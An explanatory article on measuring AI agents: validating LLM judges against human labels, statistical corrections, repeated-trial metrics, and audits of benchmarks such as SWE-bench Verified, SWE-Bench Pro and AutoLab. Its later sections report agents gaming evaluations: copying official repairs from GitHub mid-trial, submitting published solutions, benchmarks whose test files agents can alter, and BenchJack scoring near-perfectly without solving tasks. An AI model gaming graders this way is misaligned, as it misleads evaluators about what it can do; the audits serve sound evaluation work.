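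**Sensitivity** is the share of successful trials that the judge passes. The judge passed 74 of the 80 trials that people passed, or 92.5%. **Specificity** is the share of failed trials that the judge fails. The judge failed only 12 of the 20 trials that people failed, or 60%, and wrongly passed the other 40%.

This weakness doesn't show in the overall pass rates. The judge passed 82% of trials and people passed 80%, because the eight false passes and six false fails nearly cancel out. The errors wouldn't cancel for a weaker agent. If an agent succeeded in only half its trials and the judge made errors at the same rates, the judge would pass about 66% of them.

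Cohen's kappa adjusts raw agreement for the matches that would occur by chance. Suppose the judge and the clerks had assigned their verdicts independently, at their actual pass rates of 82% and 80%. Both would pass 0.82 × 0.80, or 65.6% of trials, and both would fail 0.18 × 0.20, or 3.6%. That makes 69.2% agreement by chance. Kappa is the agreement above that level, divided by the most there could have been:

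(0.86 − 0.692) / (1 − 0.692) ≈ 0.55

A kappa of 0 means agreement is no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. A judge that passed everything would score 0. For graded scores, *MedConsultBench* uses a weighted kappa, which counts large disagreements more than small ones.

Kappa also depends on how often the agent succeeds. If the agent succeeded in 95% of trials and this judge's sensitivity and specificity stayed the same, raw agreement would rise to about 91%, but kappa would fall to about 0.35. If evaluators publish only one of these figures, readers cannot calculate the others. Publishing the four numbers in the full table lets readers calculate them all.

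The sample needs enough failed trials to estimate specificity precisely. The 60% specificity in the table comes from 20 failed trials, so its 95% confidence interval runs from about 39% to 78%. With 100 failed trials and the same result, the interval would be about 50% to 69%.

### Tuning the judge and checking it again

The evaluators next look at the 14 trials on which the judge and the clerks disagreed. The evaluators should add any rule that the clerks relied on but the criteria omit, give the judge any record that the clerks used but it lacked, and correct the label wherever a clerk misread the message. Only the remaining disagreements are mistakes by the judge that a better prompt or model might fix.

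*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes this as a loop. Its developers ran a judge on items that experts had labelled, measured how often its scores matched the experts' labels, studied the mismatches, changed the prompt and ran it again, for six rounds in total. Each round also fits the prompt more closely to those items, so agreement can rise without the judge getting better on other items. If the airline changes the prompt to count "I'm afraid my hands are tied" as a clear refusal, the judge will get that trial right, but the change may not help with the next unusual phrase.

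For this reason, the evaluators should report results only from trials they didn't use for tuning. Dividing the sample by task is safest, because two trials of the same task can be nearly identical. *ScopeBench* had already used its first set of human labels while developing the judge, so to confirm the result, it collected a second set from labellers who couldn't see the judge's verdicts.

When the judge's model or prompt changes, evaluators can run the new version on the trials they have already labelled, which takes little effort. They need new labels if the agent changes, because the old transcripts don't contain the new agent's mistakes. New tasks may also need new criteria. Anthropic considers occasional human review sufficient once the system is robust. That seems reasonable when the evaluation isn't changing, but less so when a team replaces its agent's model every month.

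### When people disagree or change their minds

People disagree even about whether an agent has completed a task. In the phone-agent study, pairs of labellers gave the same verdict 88.4% of the time. In *ScopeBench*, five people reached a unanimous verdict on 68 of 100 trials, and the judge matched them on 67 of those. The judge reported a violation in nine trials where the majority did not, but in eight of those, one or two of the five people had also reported one.

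Errors like these are less worrying than a violation that the judge invented, but they can still distort the score. A judge that always matches the strictest person will report more violations than most people would. Evaluators should count errors separately for unanimous and contested trials, and check whether the errors on contested trials mostly go in one direction.

People also change their criteria as they work. Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024), in *Who Validates the Validators?*, called this "criteria drift" after watching nine software practitioners use a tool for building graders. The tool suggested criteria, wrote candidate checks for each one, and asked the user to mark outputs as good or bad so that it could keep the checks that best matched the user's marks. The outputs were names of people, companies and other entities extracted from tweets.

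The practitioners needed criteria to grade the outputs, but they discovered many of those criteria only by grading. Some wanted to add a criterion after seeing a new kind of mistake, and others reinterpreted one they already had. Two at first rejected any output that contained something other than a proper noun, then decided to accept outputs in which most of the entities were proper nouns. One gave bad grades to outputs they didn't think were bad, to stay consistent with earlier grades.

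People can agree on the wording of a criterion and still interpret it differently. All nine people wanted outputs without hashtags. One took this to mean that the model shouldn't extract "Nike" from "#Nike" at all, while another wanted "Nike" without the symbol. Both received the same code, which checked for the hashtag character, and its results matched only the second person's grades.

Shankar and colleagues doubt that more time would have settled the criteria, because people were adapting them to whatever the model produced. The study had only nine people working on one unfamiliar task, so we can't tell from it how common this is elsewhere. Drift is probably less of a problem where a written policy defines success, as with the airline's 24-hour limit. Reading more conversations could still easily change what the airline's clerks consider a clear explanation.

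The airline can allow for this by having its clerks label a small practice batch first and revise the criteria as they go. One participant in Shankar and colleagues' study thought everyone should review at least 20 examples before choosing criteria. The evaluators then finalize the wording of the criteria, regrade the practice batch and draw a fresh sample to measure the judge. If they later change a criterion, they need to measure the judge again, and they shouldn't treat scores from before and after the change as equivalent.

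### For and against majority labels

Evaluators often combine several people's labels by majority vote, which gives the single verdict per trial that a pass rate requires and removes many careless errors. If each of three people is right 90% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is right about 97% of the time. For a factual question, such as whether the agent sent a refund, most disagreements are probably mistakes, so a majority vote works well.

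Using the majority vote as the label is hardest to justify when people disagree because they read the criteria differently. A three-to-two vote and a unanimous one become the same label, so a judge is penalized equally for agreeing with two people and for agreeing with nobody. People also disagree with the majority, so a judge's score is hard to interpret without knowing how often they match it themselves. If the average clerk matches the majority label 85% of the time, a judge that matches it 84% of the time is about as good as a clerk.

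*The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) proposes comparing the judge with each person instead. The test needs at least three people and 50 to 100 items. Suppose clerks A, B and C have labelled the same messages. The test leaves out A and counts how often the judge agrees with B and C at least as well as A does, and how often A does at least as well as the judge. A statistical test then compares the two figures, with an allowance for the judge's lower cost. The evaluators repeat this for B and C, correct for running several tests, and accept the judge if it wins the comparison with at least half of the clerks.

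Calderon and colleagues tried six models with several kinds of prompt, and at least one model passed on nine of the ten datasets. A particular judge is less likely to pass. In *AltRA-Test*, a successor to the earlier test, Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026) tried 18 models on 20 datasets of text, images, audio and video. The judge passed in 35% of cases with a standard prompt and in 47% with the best prompt for each judge. The result depended mainly on the task, so success on one task is weak evidence about another.

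The newer test also doesn't require the same people to label every item, which suits an airline whose clerks work different shifts. It takes several human labels for each item, measures how well they agree, replaces one at random with the judge's label and measures again. It repeats this on many random resamples of the data. The judge passes if agreement falls by no more than a set margin in at least 95% of the resamples. The default margin is a tenth of the human disagreement. If agreement among people is 0.60, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, the margin is 0.04, so agreement may fall to 0.56 when the judge's labels are included.

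Omar and colleagues find that about 100 items are often enough, but they recommend the test only where human agreement is at least 0.2. Below that, there is too little agreement among people for a judge to preserve. A judge can also pass while disagreeing with a small group of labellers, so they propose testing each group separately when the smaller group's views matter.

A pass means the judge could stand in for a typical member of the group, not that the group is right. If the clerks can't see the booking row and all believe the agent's false claim, a judge that makes the same mistake will pass the test. These tests also don't separate false passes from false fails, so the airline would still need the table of 100 trials.

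Both tests treat each person's label as that person's view, but one person may think two answers are reasonable. Suppose the agent writes, "I'm unable to process that today." A clerk could accept this as a refusal or object that the customer might expect a cancellation tomorrow. If the form offers only "pass" and "fail", the clerk has to choose. Two clerks with the same doubts may choose differently, and so may a clerk and a model judge.

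Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, use "rating indeterminacy" for cases where more than one answer is reasonable. They prove that evaluators can't use forced choices alone to recover every answer people found reasonable, unless the instructions say how to resolve such cases. Their first recommendation is to add a "Maybe" option and tell people to use it whenever both answers are reasonable. Otherwise, people can mark every answer they would accept, and evaluators can compare those sets with the judge's.

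The method used to validate judges can change which one looks best. In an example on toxic online comments, the judge that ranked first on sets of acceptable answers came seventh of eight on forced choices. The published version of *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, which covers 11 rating tasks and nine models, finds that judges chosen by the usual method can perform up to 31% worse than those chosen with sets of acceptable answers.

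These figures show how large the problem could be, but not how often it occurs. The existing datasets contained only forced choices from people, so Guerdan and colleagues simulated which other answers those people would have accepted, using a range of assumptions based on how models behaved. Their tasks also involved short texts such as summaries and comments, not agents at work. Still, the remedy required little data in their experiments, where collecting both kinds of rating for 100 items worked almost as well as having full information.

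A "Maybe" leaves the decision to whoever uses the score. If the clerks mark 80 of the airline's messages as clear passes, 12 as clear failures and eight as "Maybe", the pass rate is 80% or 88%, depending on how the airline counts the eight. An airline worried about complaints might count them as failures. It should choose the rule before it knows which of two competing agents the rule would favor.

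## What statistics can correct when a judge makes mistakes

The airline's clerks can't label every trial, so most of the agent's score will come from a judge that makes mistakes. If evaluators know how often the judge makes each kind of mistake, they can estimate the true pass rate from the pass rate based on its verdicts.

### Working back from the judge's pass rate

Let t be the agent's true success rate and p the share of trials that the judge passes. Some of those trials succeeded and the judge recognised it, which accounts for t × sensitivity. The others failed and the judge let them through, which accounts for (1 − t) × (1 − specificity). Together:

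p = t × sensitivity + (1 − t) × (1 − specificity)

Solving for t gives:

t = (p + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

This is the Rogan–Gladen correction, which Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to model judges.

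In the 100 trials that the clerks labelled, the judge's sensitivity was 0.925 and its specificity 0.60, so p = 0.40 + 0.525t. Correcting the observed pass rate of 0.82 gives 0.42 / 0.525 = 0.80, which matches the clerks' own figure, as it should. The judge also understates differences between agents, because a 10-point rise in the true rate raises the judge's figure by only about five points. It overrates agents whose true rate is below 84% and underrates those above it.

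Suppose the airline updates its agent and the judge now passes 90% of trials. If the judge's error rates haven't changed, the correction gives 0.50 / 0.525, or about 95%, which is a large improvement. But the update may have made the agent's failures more convincing. If the judge now catches only 20% of them, the correction gives (0.90 + 0.20 − 1) / (0.925 + 0.20 − 1) = 0.10 / 0.125 = 0.80, and the agent hasn't improved. The judge's pass rate is the same in both cases, so the airline needs human labels on the new agent's trials to tell them apart.

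### How uncertain the corrected score is

Even for the original agent, the correction is imprecise. The specificity was estimated from only 20 failed trials, so it could plausibly be anywhere from 39% to 78%. Those two values give true success rates of 67% and 85%.

The sensitivity and the judge's overall pass rate are also estimates. Lee and colleagues combine all three sources of error:

standard error = √[ p(1 − p)/n + (1 − t)² × specificity × (1 − specificity)/m₀ + t² × sensitivity × (1 − sensitivity)/m₁ ] / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

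Here n is the number of trials that only the judge graded, and people labelled m₀ other trials as failed and m₁ as successful. Suppose the judge grades 1,000 further trials of the original agent and passes 82%. With the small-sample adjustments that Lee and colleagues recommend, the 95% interval for the true success rate is about 67% to 93%.

The clerks' 100 labels alone give an interval of about 72% to 88%. The airline would therefore get a less precise estimate by using the judge's thousand verdicts than by ignoring them. This happens because the formula divides by 0.525, which nearly doubles every error in the numerator. If a judge guesses at random, the denominator is zero and the formula gives no answer.

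Lee and colleagues work out when the correction does better than human labels alone. By their formula, a judge with equal sensitivity and specificity needs both to be above about 85%, even in the most favourable case, where the agent succeeds half the time. They tested seven judges on votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people choose the better of two models' answers, and none was accurate enough. GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on AlpacaEval, another set of comparisons between answers.

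Evaluators can narrow the interval by choosing which trials to label. About a third of the airline's 100 labelled trials should be failures under Lee and colleagues' rule of thumb, but only 20 are. They suggest first labelling about ten failures and ten successes, then using the results to decide how to split the remaining labels between the two.

They also simulated a judge with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7, using 1,000 judged responses and 200 labelled ones. The intervals from the uncorrected scores almost never contained the true rate, except where false positives and false negatives cancelled out. The corrected intervals contained it about 95% of the time. This confirms the arithmetic, but the simulated judge had the same error rates on both sets of responses, and a real judge may not.

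### Adding a few human labels to many verdicts

**Prediction-powered inference** corrects the judge's score without estimating the two error rates. The evaluators label a random sample of the agent's own trials, subtract the human average from the judge's average on that sample, and then subtract this difference from the judge's score on the full set.

In the example of the updated agent with the convincing failures, the judge passes 90% of 1,000 trials. The clerks label another 100 trials, drawn at random, and pass 80 of them, while the judge passes 90 of the same 100. The judge therefore overstates the pass rate by 10 percentage points, so the corrected estimate is 90 − 10 = 80%. The evaluators don't need to know why the judge is wrong, because the random sample already includes the new agent's convincing failures.

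If the judge is poor, subtracting its error can add more noise than its verdicts remove. A refinement called PPI++ therefore gives the judge a weight:

estimate = human pass rate + weight × (judge's pass rate on unlabelled trials − judge's pass rate on labelled trials)

With a weight of 0, the evaluators use only the human labels. They choose the weight that makes the estimate least variable, which is about 0.5 for the original agent. Suppose the judge passes 84% of the 1,000 unlabelled trials but only 82% of the labelled ones. The labelled trials were probably a little harder than the rest, so the evaluators raise the estimate by half of the two-point difference, from 80% to 81%.

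With 100 labels and 1,000 further verdicts at the same 82% pass rate, the three methods compare as follows:

| Method | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Clerks' labels alone | 80% | 72% to 88% |
| Rogan–Gladen correction | 80% | 67% to 93% |
| PPI++ | 80% | 73% to 87% |

The gain over the clerks' labels is small because the judge is weak. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, gives a formula for how many human labels such a combination is worth:

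effective labels = labels / (1 − r² × (1 − labels / all trials))

where r is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the human ones. For the original agent r² is about 0.30, so the 100 labels do the work of about 137. For the updated agent r² is only about 0.03, and the judge adds almost nothing. Arawjo recommends an r² of at least 0.4, and at least 30 human labels for each system under comparison. Below an r² of about 0.2, he considers the judge not worth using.

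Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, compared the methods on real votes from Chatbot Arena. They had two judges assess three pairs of models and used a tenth of the human votes, between 41 and 49 per pair, to correct each judge. PPI++ gave 90% intervals 27 to 30 points wide, while the Rogan–Gladen correction gave intervals 76 to 96 points wide, which is most of the scale. For three of the six combinations of judge and model pair, the uncorrected interval missed the true rate in all 1,000 random splits of the data.

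A judge that agrees closely with people can still need correction. In one of Arawjo's simulations, a biased judge had a kappa of 0.81 on yes/no verdicts, but tests on its raw scores found a difference between two equally good systems about 37% of the time, instead of the intended 5%. Agreement is an average over all items, so it can be high even when the judge favours one of the two systems.

Arawjo also constructed an example where a developer tells a writing assistant to be more concise, but the judge is biased toward long answers. The judge's scores showed no difference between the two versions, although the concise one was 1.5 points better on a 25-point scale. With 15 human labels per version, the corrected estimate of the improvement was 1.43 points. The data were synthetic, so the example shows that the method can work, but not how often a judge's errors hide a real gain.

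### Using one agent's labels for another

Lee and colleagues prefer the Rogan–Gladen correction, and Chen and colleagues prefer PPI++. They disagree mainly because they make different assumptions about where the labels come from.

Prediction-powered inference needs labels for a random sample of the trials under evaluation. Suppose the airline reuses the labels from its original agent, where the judge was two points too generous, to score a weaker agent that succeeds half the time. If the judge's sensitivity and specificity stay the same, it passes 66% of the weaker agent's trials. Subtracting two points gives 64%, which is 14 points too high. The Rogan–Gladen correction gives the right answer, 50%, because only the mix of successes and failures has changed. Lee and colleagues show the same result in simulation and argue that the Rogan–Gladen correction therefore suits evaluators who collect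 labels once and reuse them.

That argument depends on the judge's error rates staying the same from one agent to the next. *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (2026) tested this by correcting each judge with labels from one agent and applying the result to another. The average error in comparisons between agents rose from 4.3 to 6.7 points, and in 58% of 180 comparisons the correction was worse than leaving the judge's scores alone. The size of the effect is uncertain, and one of the two confidence intervals for the increase just includes zero.

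*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that applying the same correction to two models can make a judge's comparison of them worse. In its example, two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, answered biology questions from an exam-style test. Gemma was 4.8 points more accurate, but the judge's raw scores put it 12.7 points behind. The shared correction put it 33 points behind, with a 95% interval of 19 to 49 points. A single correction couldn't fit both models because the judge was better at telling right answers from wrong ones for Qwen than for Gemma. Sensitivity plus specificity minus 1 was 0.38 for Qwen's answers and 0.09 for Gemma's.

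PPI++ with separate labels for each model put Gemma ahead, but by 14.9 points, about three times the true gap. These were exam answers from small models rather than agents' work, and stronger judges may be more consistent. Fiedler recommends reporting the judge's sensitivity, specificity and their sum minus 1 for each model, with intervals. But a shared correction can be wrong even when these values are similar. On maths questions, the two models were nearly tied and the judge's error rates didn't differ significantly between them, yet the shared correction put Gemma 8.9 points behind.

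When labels for the new agent aren't available, evaluators can report a range. If the airline thinks the judge's specificity for its updated agent is between 0.20 and 0.60, the observed 90% corresponds to a true rate between 80% and 95%. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) recommends reporting a set of possible values in such cases, along with human checks on a random sample of trials. Its protocol has not yet been tested on real agents with live judges.

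### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

So far the score has been the chance that one trial succeeds. For k trials of the same task, **pass@k** is the chance that at least one succeeds, and **pass^k** is the chance that all do. Yao and colleagues introduced pass^k in *τ-bench* because customers need an agent that is right every time. pass@k is more useful to a programmer who can test five proposed repairs and keep one that works.

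Anthropic illustrates pass^k with an agent that succeeds in 75% of trials, so its chance of succeeding three times in a row is 0.75³, or about 42%. This calculation is correct for a single task, but not for a set of tasks whose success rates differ and average 75%. Suppose the agent always succeeds at one task and succeeds half the time at another. Its pass^3 is 1 on the first task and 0.5³ = 0.125 on the second, which averages to about 0.56. For ten trials, the average pass^k is about 0.50, whereas 0.75¹⁰ is about 0.06. Evaluators should therefore calculate either measure for each task before averaging.

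In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran coding agents ten times on each of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. One agent succeeded in 34.4% of single trials. If every task had been equally hard for it, its pass@5 would have been 88% and its pass^5 about 0.5%. The actual figures were 52.9% and 15.5%, because the agent reliably solved some tasks and rarely or never solved others.

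With few trials, even the calculation for one task needs care. Suppose the agent succeeds in four of five trials. There are ten ways to choose three of the five, and four of them contain only successes, so the unbiased estimate of pass^3 is 0.40. Cubing the observed 80% success rate gives 0.51, and Milletarì and Kundu (2026) explain in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* that this shortcut is too high on average. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026), which tests agents on business tasks with 20 trials each, uses the shortcut. But the unbiased estimate is zero whenever a task has fewer than k successes, so it doesn't distinguish an agent that falls one success short from one that always fails.

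A judge's mistakes also add up over repeated trials. The airline's judge passes 40% of failed trials. If its errors are independent, then on a task the agent always fails, the judge will pass at least one of five trials 92% of the time, which greatly inflates pass@5. False fails similarly lower pass^k. On a task the agent always completes, the judge will pass all eight trials only 54% of the time.

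### Why 400 trials can count as 20

Repeated trials of one task resemble each other, so they carry less information than the same number of trials on different tasks. Milletarì and Kundu simulated 20 tasks with 20 trials each and an average success rate of 48%. Treating the 400 trials as independent gives a standard error of 2.5 percentage points. Calculating it from the variation among the 20 task averages gives 7.3 points, almost three times as large.

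The larger figure is right if the evaluator wants to know how the agent would do on other tasks of the same kind. The variance of the average score is then:

(variance between tasks + average variance within a task / trials per task) / number of tasks

More trials per task reduce only the second term. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, works through a case in which success rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Running two trials per task instead of one cuts the variance by a third, and running four cuts it by half. More trials can never cut it by more than two thirds, but adding tasks can keep reducing it.

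Different tasks can also be related. If ten of the airline's tasks test the same insurance clause, an agent that misreads the clause may fail all ten. Evaluators should then group those tasks and use a **clustered standard error**, which accounts for correlation within each group. For a reading test with many questions about each passage, Miller found that the clustered standard error was three times the ordinary one.

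*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) points out that only the variation between runs matters if the airline cares only about its own 20 tasks, perhaps because they cover every kind of cancellation it receives. Counting only that variation would reduce the standard error in Milletarì and Kundu's simulation to about 2.0 points. Bjarnason and colleagues found that a coding agent's best and worst runs on the same 500 tasks differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points, depending on the agent and its settings. An improvement of two or three points in a single run could therefore still be luck.

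### Comparing two agents on the same tasks

Evaluators can remove much of the noise from a comparison of two agents by giving both the same tasks and averaging the difference in their scores across tasks. Task difficulty then affects both agents and largely cancels out.

Milletarì and Kundu compared a model on 98 retail tasks before and after further training. Its average success rate rose from 64.0% to 67.9%, with a standard error of about four points on each figure. If the two results had come from separate sets of tasks, the standard error of the difference would have been about 5.9 points, and the gain could easily have been chance. Pairing the results by task reduced that error to 0.8 points, so the gain was clear. The success rate rose on 45 tasks and fell on 16, although most of those changes were small enough to be noise.

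Comparing two agents on the same tasks doesn't remove a judge's bias toward one of them, because the bias is part of the difference between their scores on every task. To correct for it, the clerks need to label both agents' trials on the same randomly chosen tasks.

All these methods treat the human labels as correct. If the clerks wrongly pass five of every 100 trials, the corrected score will be about five points too high, and collecting more labels will only narrow the interval around the wrong number. A program that checks the database has the same limitation. If one of 20 tasks specifies the wrong outcome, an agent that does the right thing will lose five points, however many trials the evaluators run.

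## Audits of published tasks and tests

To find such a task, somebody has to read it, run its grader and look for answers that the grader scores wrongly. Researchers have done this for many published benchmarks (sets of tasks released with their graders) and have often found faults in at least a quarter of the tasks.

### Task validity and outcome validity

In July 2025, Zhu and colleagues published the Agentic Benchmark Checklist, which separates two conditions for a meaningful score. **Task validity** means an agent can succeed at a task if and only if it has the ability the task is meant to measure. **Outcome validity** means the grader passes a trial if and only if the agent succeeded. In the airline example, a cancellation left over from an earlier trial breaks task validity, and a grader that reads the wrong booking breaks outcome validity.

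Zhu and colleagues based the checklist on 17 widely used benchmarks, earlier reports of faults and their own experience. They then applied it to ten open-source benchmarks and ran experiments to measure the faults they found. Seven of the ten had problems with task validity and seven with outcome validity. All ten fell short on reporting, the third part of the checklist, and eight didn't acknowledge weaknesses in their own design. These were some of the largest effects:

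| Benchmark | Flaw | Effect on the score |
|---|---|---|
| τ-bench, airline tasks | In 38% of tasks, the right outcome is an unchanged database | An agent that does nothing scores 38% |
| SWE-Lancer (paid programming jobs) | The agent can alter the test files | An agent can score 100% without solving a task |
| KernelBench (code for graphics chips) | The test inputs vary in value but never in shape or memory layout | About 31 points too high |
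| OSWorld, browser tasks | Websites changed after release, which broke 13 of 46 tasks | 28 points too low for one leading agent |

The first two figures show how much an agent could gain, but agents that tried to do the tasks may have gained much less. The other two come from work by real agents. Even a flaw that nobody exploits can make a score hard to interpret. An agent built on GPT-4o scored 35% on τ-bench's airline tasks, but doing nothing scores 38%, so the agent's score alone doesn't show even partial competence.

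The checklist can also guide repairs. Zhu and colleagues used it on CVE-Bench, a cybersecurity benchmark whose grader gave credit for some failed attacks. Fixing this and a second fault removed a 33-point overestimate.

### Why OpenAI built SWE-bench Verified and then retired it

The best-documented audits concern SWE-bench, the larger set of repair tasks from which OpenAI selected SWE-bench Verified. Each project's developers wrote the hidden tests to check their own repair, so the tests may reject other repairs that work equally well.

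*Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (OpenAI, 2024) describes how OpenAI worked with 93 software developers to remove unfair tasks from SWE-bench. Three developers rated each of 1,699 tasks on whether the problem report was too vague and whether the tests would reject valid repairs. OpenAI dropped a task if any of the three found a serious fault. This removed 68.3% of the tasks, and 500 of the rest became SWE-bench Verified.

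One faulty task came from scikit-learn, a machine-learning library. A user had reported that a function ignored one of its settings. The tests passed only if the repaired function warned users that the setting would be removed, using the exact words the library's developers had agreed on in a discussion the agent couldn't see.

GPT-4o's best score rose from 16% on the original benchmark to 33.2% on the cleaned one. Scores also rose among tasks of similar difficulty, so the gain didn't come only from dropping hard tasks.

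By February 2026, the best score on SWE-bench Verified had reached 80.9%, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures were due to the models or the tasks. For *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), at least six engineers reviewed each of 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 model hadn't solved consistently in 64 runs. They found serious faults in 59.4% of these tasks.

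In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests were too narrow because they required details of one particular solution. For example, the developers of pylint, a tool that checks Python code, added a function called `get_annotation` in one repair. The tests load that function by name, but the name does not appear in the problem report, so a working repair that uses another name fails.

In another 18.8%, the tests were too wide, meaning they checked for behaviour the task didn't ask for. For example, the developers of sympy, a mathematics library, fixed three problems with one change. The agent gets a description of only one of them, but the tests cover all three.

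OpenAI chose tasks that a model had struggled with, so the 59.4% doesn't apply to the whole benchmark. It amounts to 82 tasks, or 16% of the 500. If an agent could solve none of those 82 fairly, its highest fair score would be about 84%, barely above the record at the time.

### Contamination

OpenAI's other reason for retiring SWE-bench Verified was **contamination**, the presence of a benchmark's tasks or answers in a model's training data. OpenAI had warned in 2024 that this was likely because the problems and their fixes are public.

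OpenAI became suspicious when its GPT-5.2 model solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required a parameter called `edit_only` that was not in the problem report. The model's reasoning shows that it had learned the parameter from a later version of Django, the web framework it was repairing.

OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, about every task in the benchmark. Each of the three could reproduce the official repair or specific wording from the problem report for some tasks. A second model checked the clearest cases to make sure GPT-5 hadn't revealed too much in its questions.

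These probes show that the models had seen some of the tasks, but not how much this raised their scores. Comparing performance on familiar and unfamiliar problems gives a rough idea. *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026) cites a 2024 study by Riddell, Ni and Cohan, who found a gap of 32 to 62.5% between models' performance on the coding problems most and least similar to their training data. Problems that appear often in training data may also be easier, which could explain part of that gap.

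### SWE-Bench Pro

OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-Bench Pro, which has longer tasks with written requirements. The best score on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI withdrew the recommendation in July 2026 after another audit.

In OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 tasks for review. AI agents ran the flagged tasks' tests and studied failed attempts, and a researcher then judged 200 tasks to be broken (27.4% of all 731). In a separate review, five engineers examined each flagged task, and 249 were judged broken (34.1%). OpenAI's estimate of about 30% lies between these results. It could be too low, because neither review covered the 445 tasks that the filter had let through.

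*SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes one person's audit of the full set of tasks, which found 15 to 24% of them unsolvable. The auditor reported the problem to the benchmark's maintainers and got no reply.

In October 2026, a team from Scale AI and Reflection AI released a repaired version of SWE-Bench Pro (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026, *SWE-Bench Pro V2*). The team repaired 391 tasks and discarded 89, together 66% of the original. This is more than twice OpenAI's estimate, but 247 of those tasks mainly had faults in the grading setup or the container, and the team classed another 21 as miscellaneous. The remaining 212 had faulty descriptions or tests. They make up 29% of the original benchmark, which is close to OpenAI's figure, although the two audits may not have flagged the same tasks.

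Their examples include two flaws that the OpenAI audits also describe:

- **Weak tests:** One task asked for a cache, which stores data for quick reuse. The tests covered only what happened when something went wrong, so a cache that never stored anything passed.
- **Misleading descriptions:** Another task said that a function would receive one type of object, but the test gave it a different type.

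A third flaw made tasks too easy, because some descriptions walked through the official solution file by file.

To find such faults, Dan and colleagues had one language model compare each task's description with its tests and official solution, and another read the failed runs of four agent setups. The second method caught 39 tasks that the first had missed, since some faults appear only when a strong agent writes a sensible solution that fails the tests. Twenty-three engineers then checked every flag and found that 45 of the 200 flagged tasks did not have the reported fault.

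After the engineers rewrote a task description, a colleague who had seen neither the original task nor its solution wrote a program from the new text. The team kept the rewrite only if that program passed the hidden tests. In one task, agents had to list the applications on a Mac. The tests required the name "Sample", but agents reasonably reported "Sample.app". No agent setup had solved the task before the team added the missing naming rule, and all five systems solved it afterwards.

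*What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (2026) also guards against false alarms. It had two AI models audit 2,265 tasks from SWE-Gym, a training set for coding agents. To report that a test was too strict, a model had to write an alternative repair and show that the test rejected it. The audit found overly strict tests in 1,091 tasks, or 48%. Running a test proves that it rejects the repair, but the models still have to judge whether the repair is correct. They disagreed about 128 of the 1,091 tasks.

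Agents can also look up answers during a trial, which is a different problem from contamination. Dan and colleagues report that one leading model copied official repairs from GitHub, the site that hosts the projects, on 351 of the tasks it solved. When they blocked GitHub, the model solved only 237 of those tasks. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-Bench Pro from its rankings because some models copied repairs from the projects' histories.

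### Shortcuts in AutoLab

Shao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?*, use "protocol validity" for the requirement that an agent can't score well without the ability under test, given everything it can see and do. This is close to task validity, but they ask separately whether a shortcut existed, whether the agent used it, and whether the grader gave credit for the result.

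An audit of all 36 tasks in AutoLab, a benchmark of long research and engineering projects, found that 24 let an agent score without doing the intended work.

| Source of the shortcut | Tasks | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation pipeline | 11 | The harness times a sorting program five times on the same numbers, so a stored answer could replace the sorting |
| Hidden state | 8 | The agent can read the correct answers for the data used in grading |
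| Public answer | 4 | The best known solution is already published |
| Predictable construction | 1 | The fixed structure of the data points to the solution |

The evaluation pipeline and hidden state together account for 19 of the 24. These faults are relatively easy to fix, since evaluators can generate new data for each timed run and keep the answers in a separate container.

Several agents did the work properly even though a shortcut was available. In the sorting task, the agent wrote a real sorting program. In a task to match records from two tables, the agent could have read the expected results, but it wrote a genuine solution without using them.

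In another task, an agent had to search for the shortest fixed sequence of comparisons that would sort any 16 values. It submitted the published solution and received full marks. **Reward hacking** means raising the score by exploiting the grader or environment instead of doing the task. The paper's abstract reports "exposures and reward hacking" in 66.7% of AutoLab tasks, but that figure counts every task with a shortcut, whether or not an agent used it.

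Shao and colleagues examined 494 passing runs on Frontier Science, a set of research problems, and found that 331 had misleading scores, mostly because the agent had found the paper behind the problem and copied its solution. Runs that closely matched the paper scored 0.85 on average, compared with 0.40 for the rest.

### Does an unused shortcut invalidate a score?

Researchers disagree about whether a shortcut matters if no agent has taken it. In *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) argue that benchmarks must be "secure by design". They built BenchJack, a coding agent that searches for ways to score without doing the tasks, and ran it on ten popular benchmarks. It found 219 flaws and reached near-perfect scores on nine of the ten without solving any tasks.

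The flaws fall into a few broad types. Some benchmarks run the agent and the grader in the same environment, leave answers where the agent can find them, or rely on results that the agent can change. Others match text too loosely or give the agent permissions it doesn't need.

Shao and colleagues also think a benchmark shouldn't depend on agents not using shortcuts, because a stronger agent may find one that earlier agents missed. But they treat an individual score as misleading only if a shortcut affected it.

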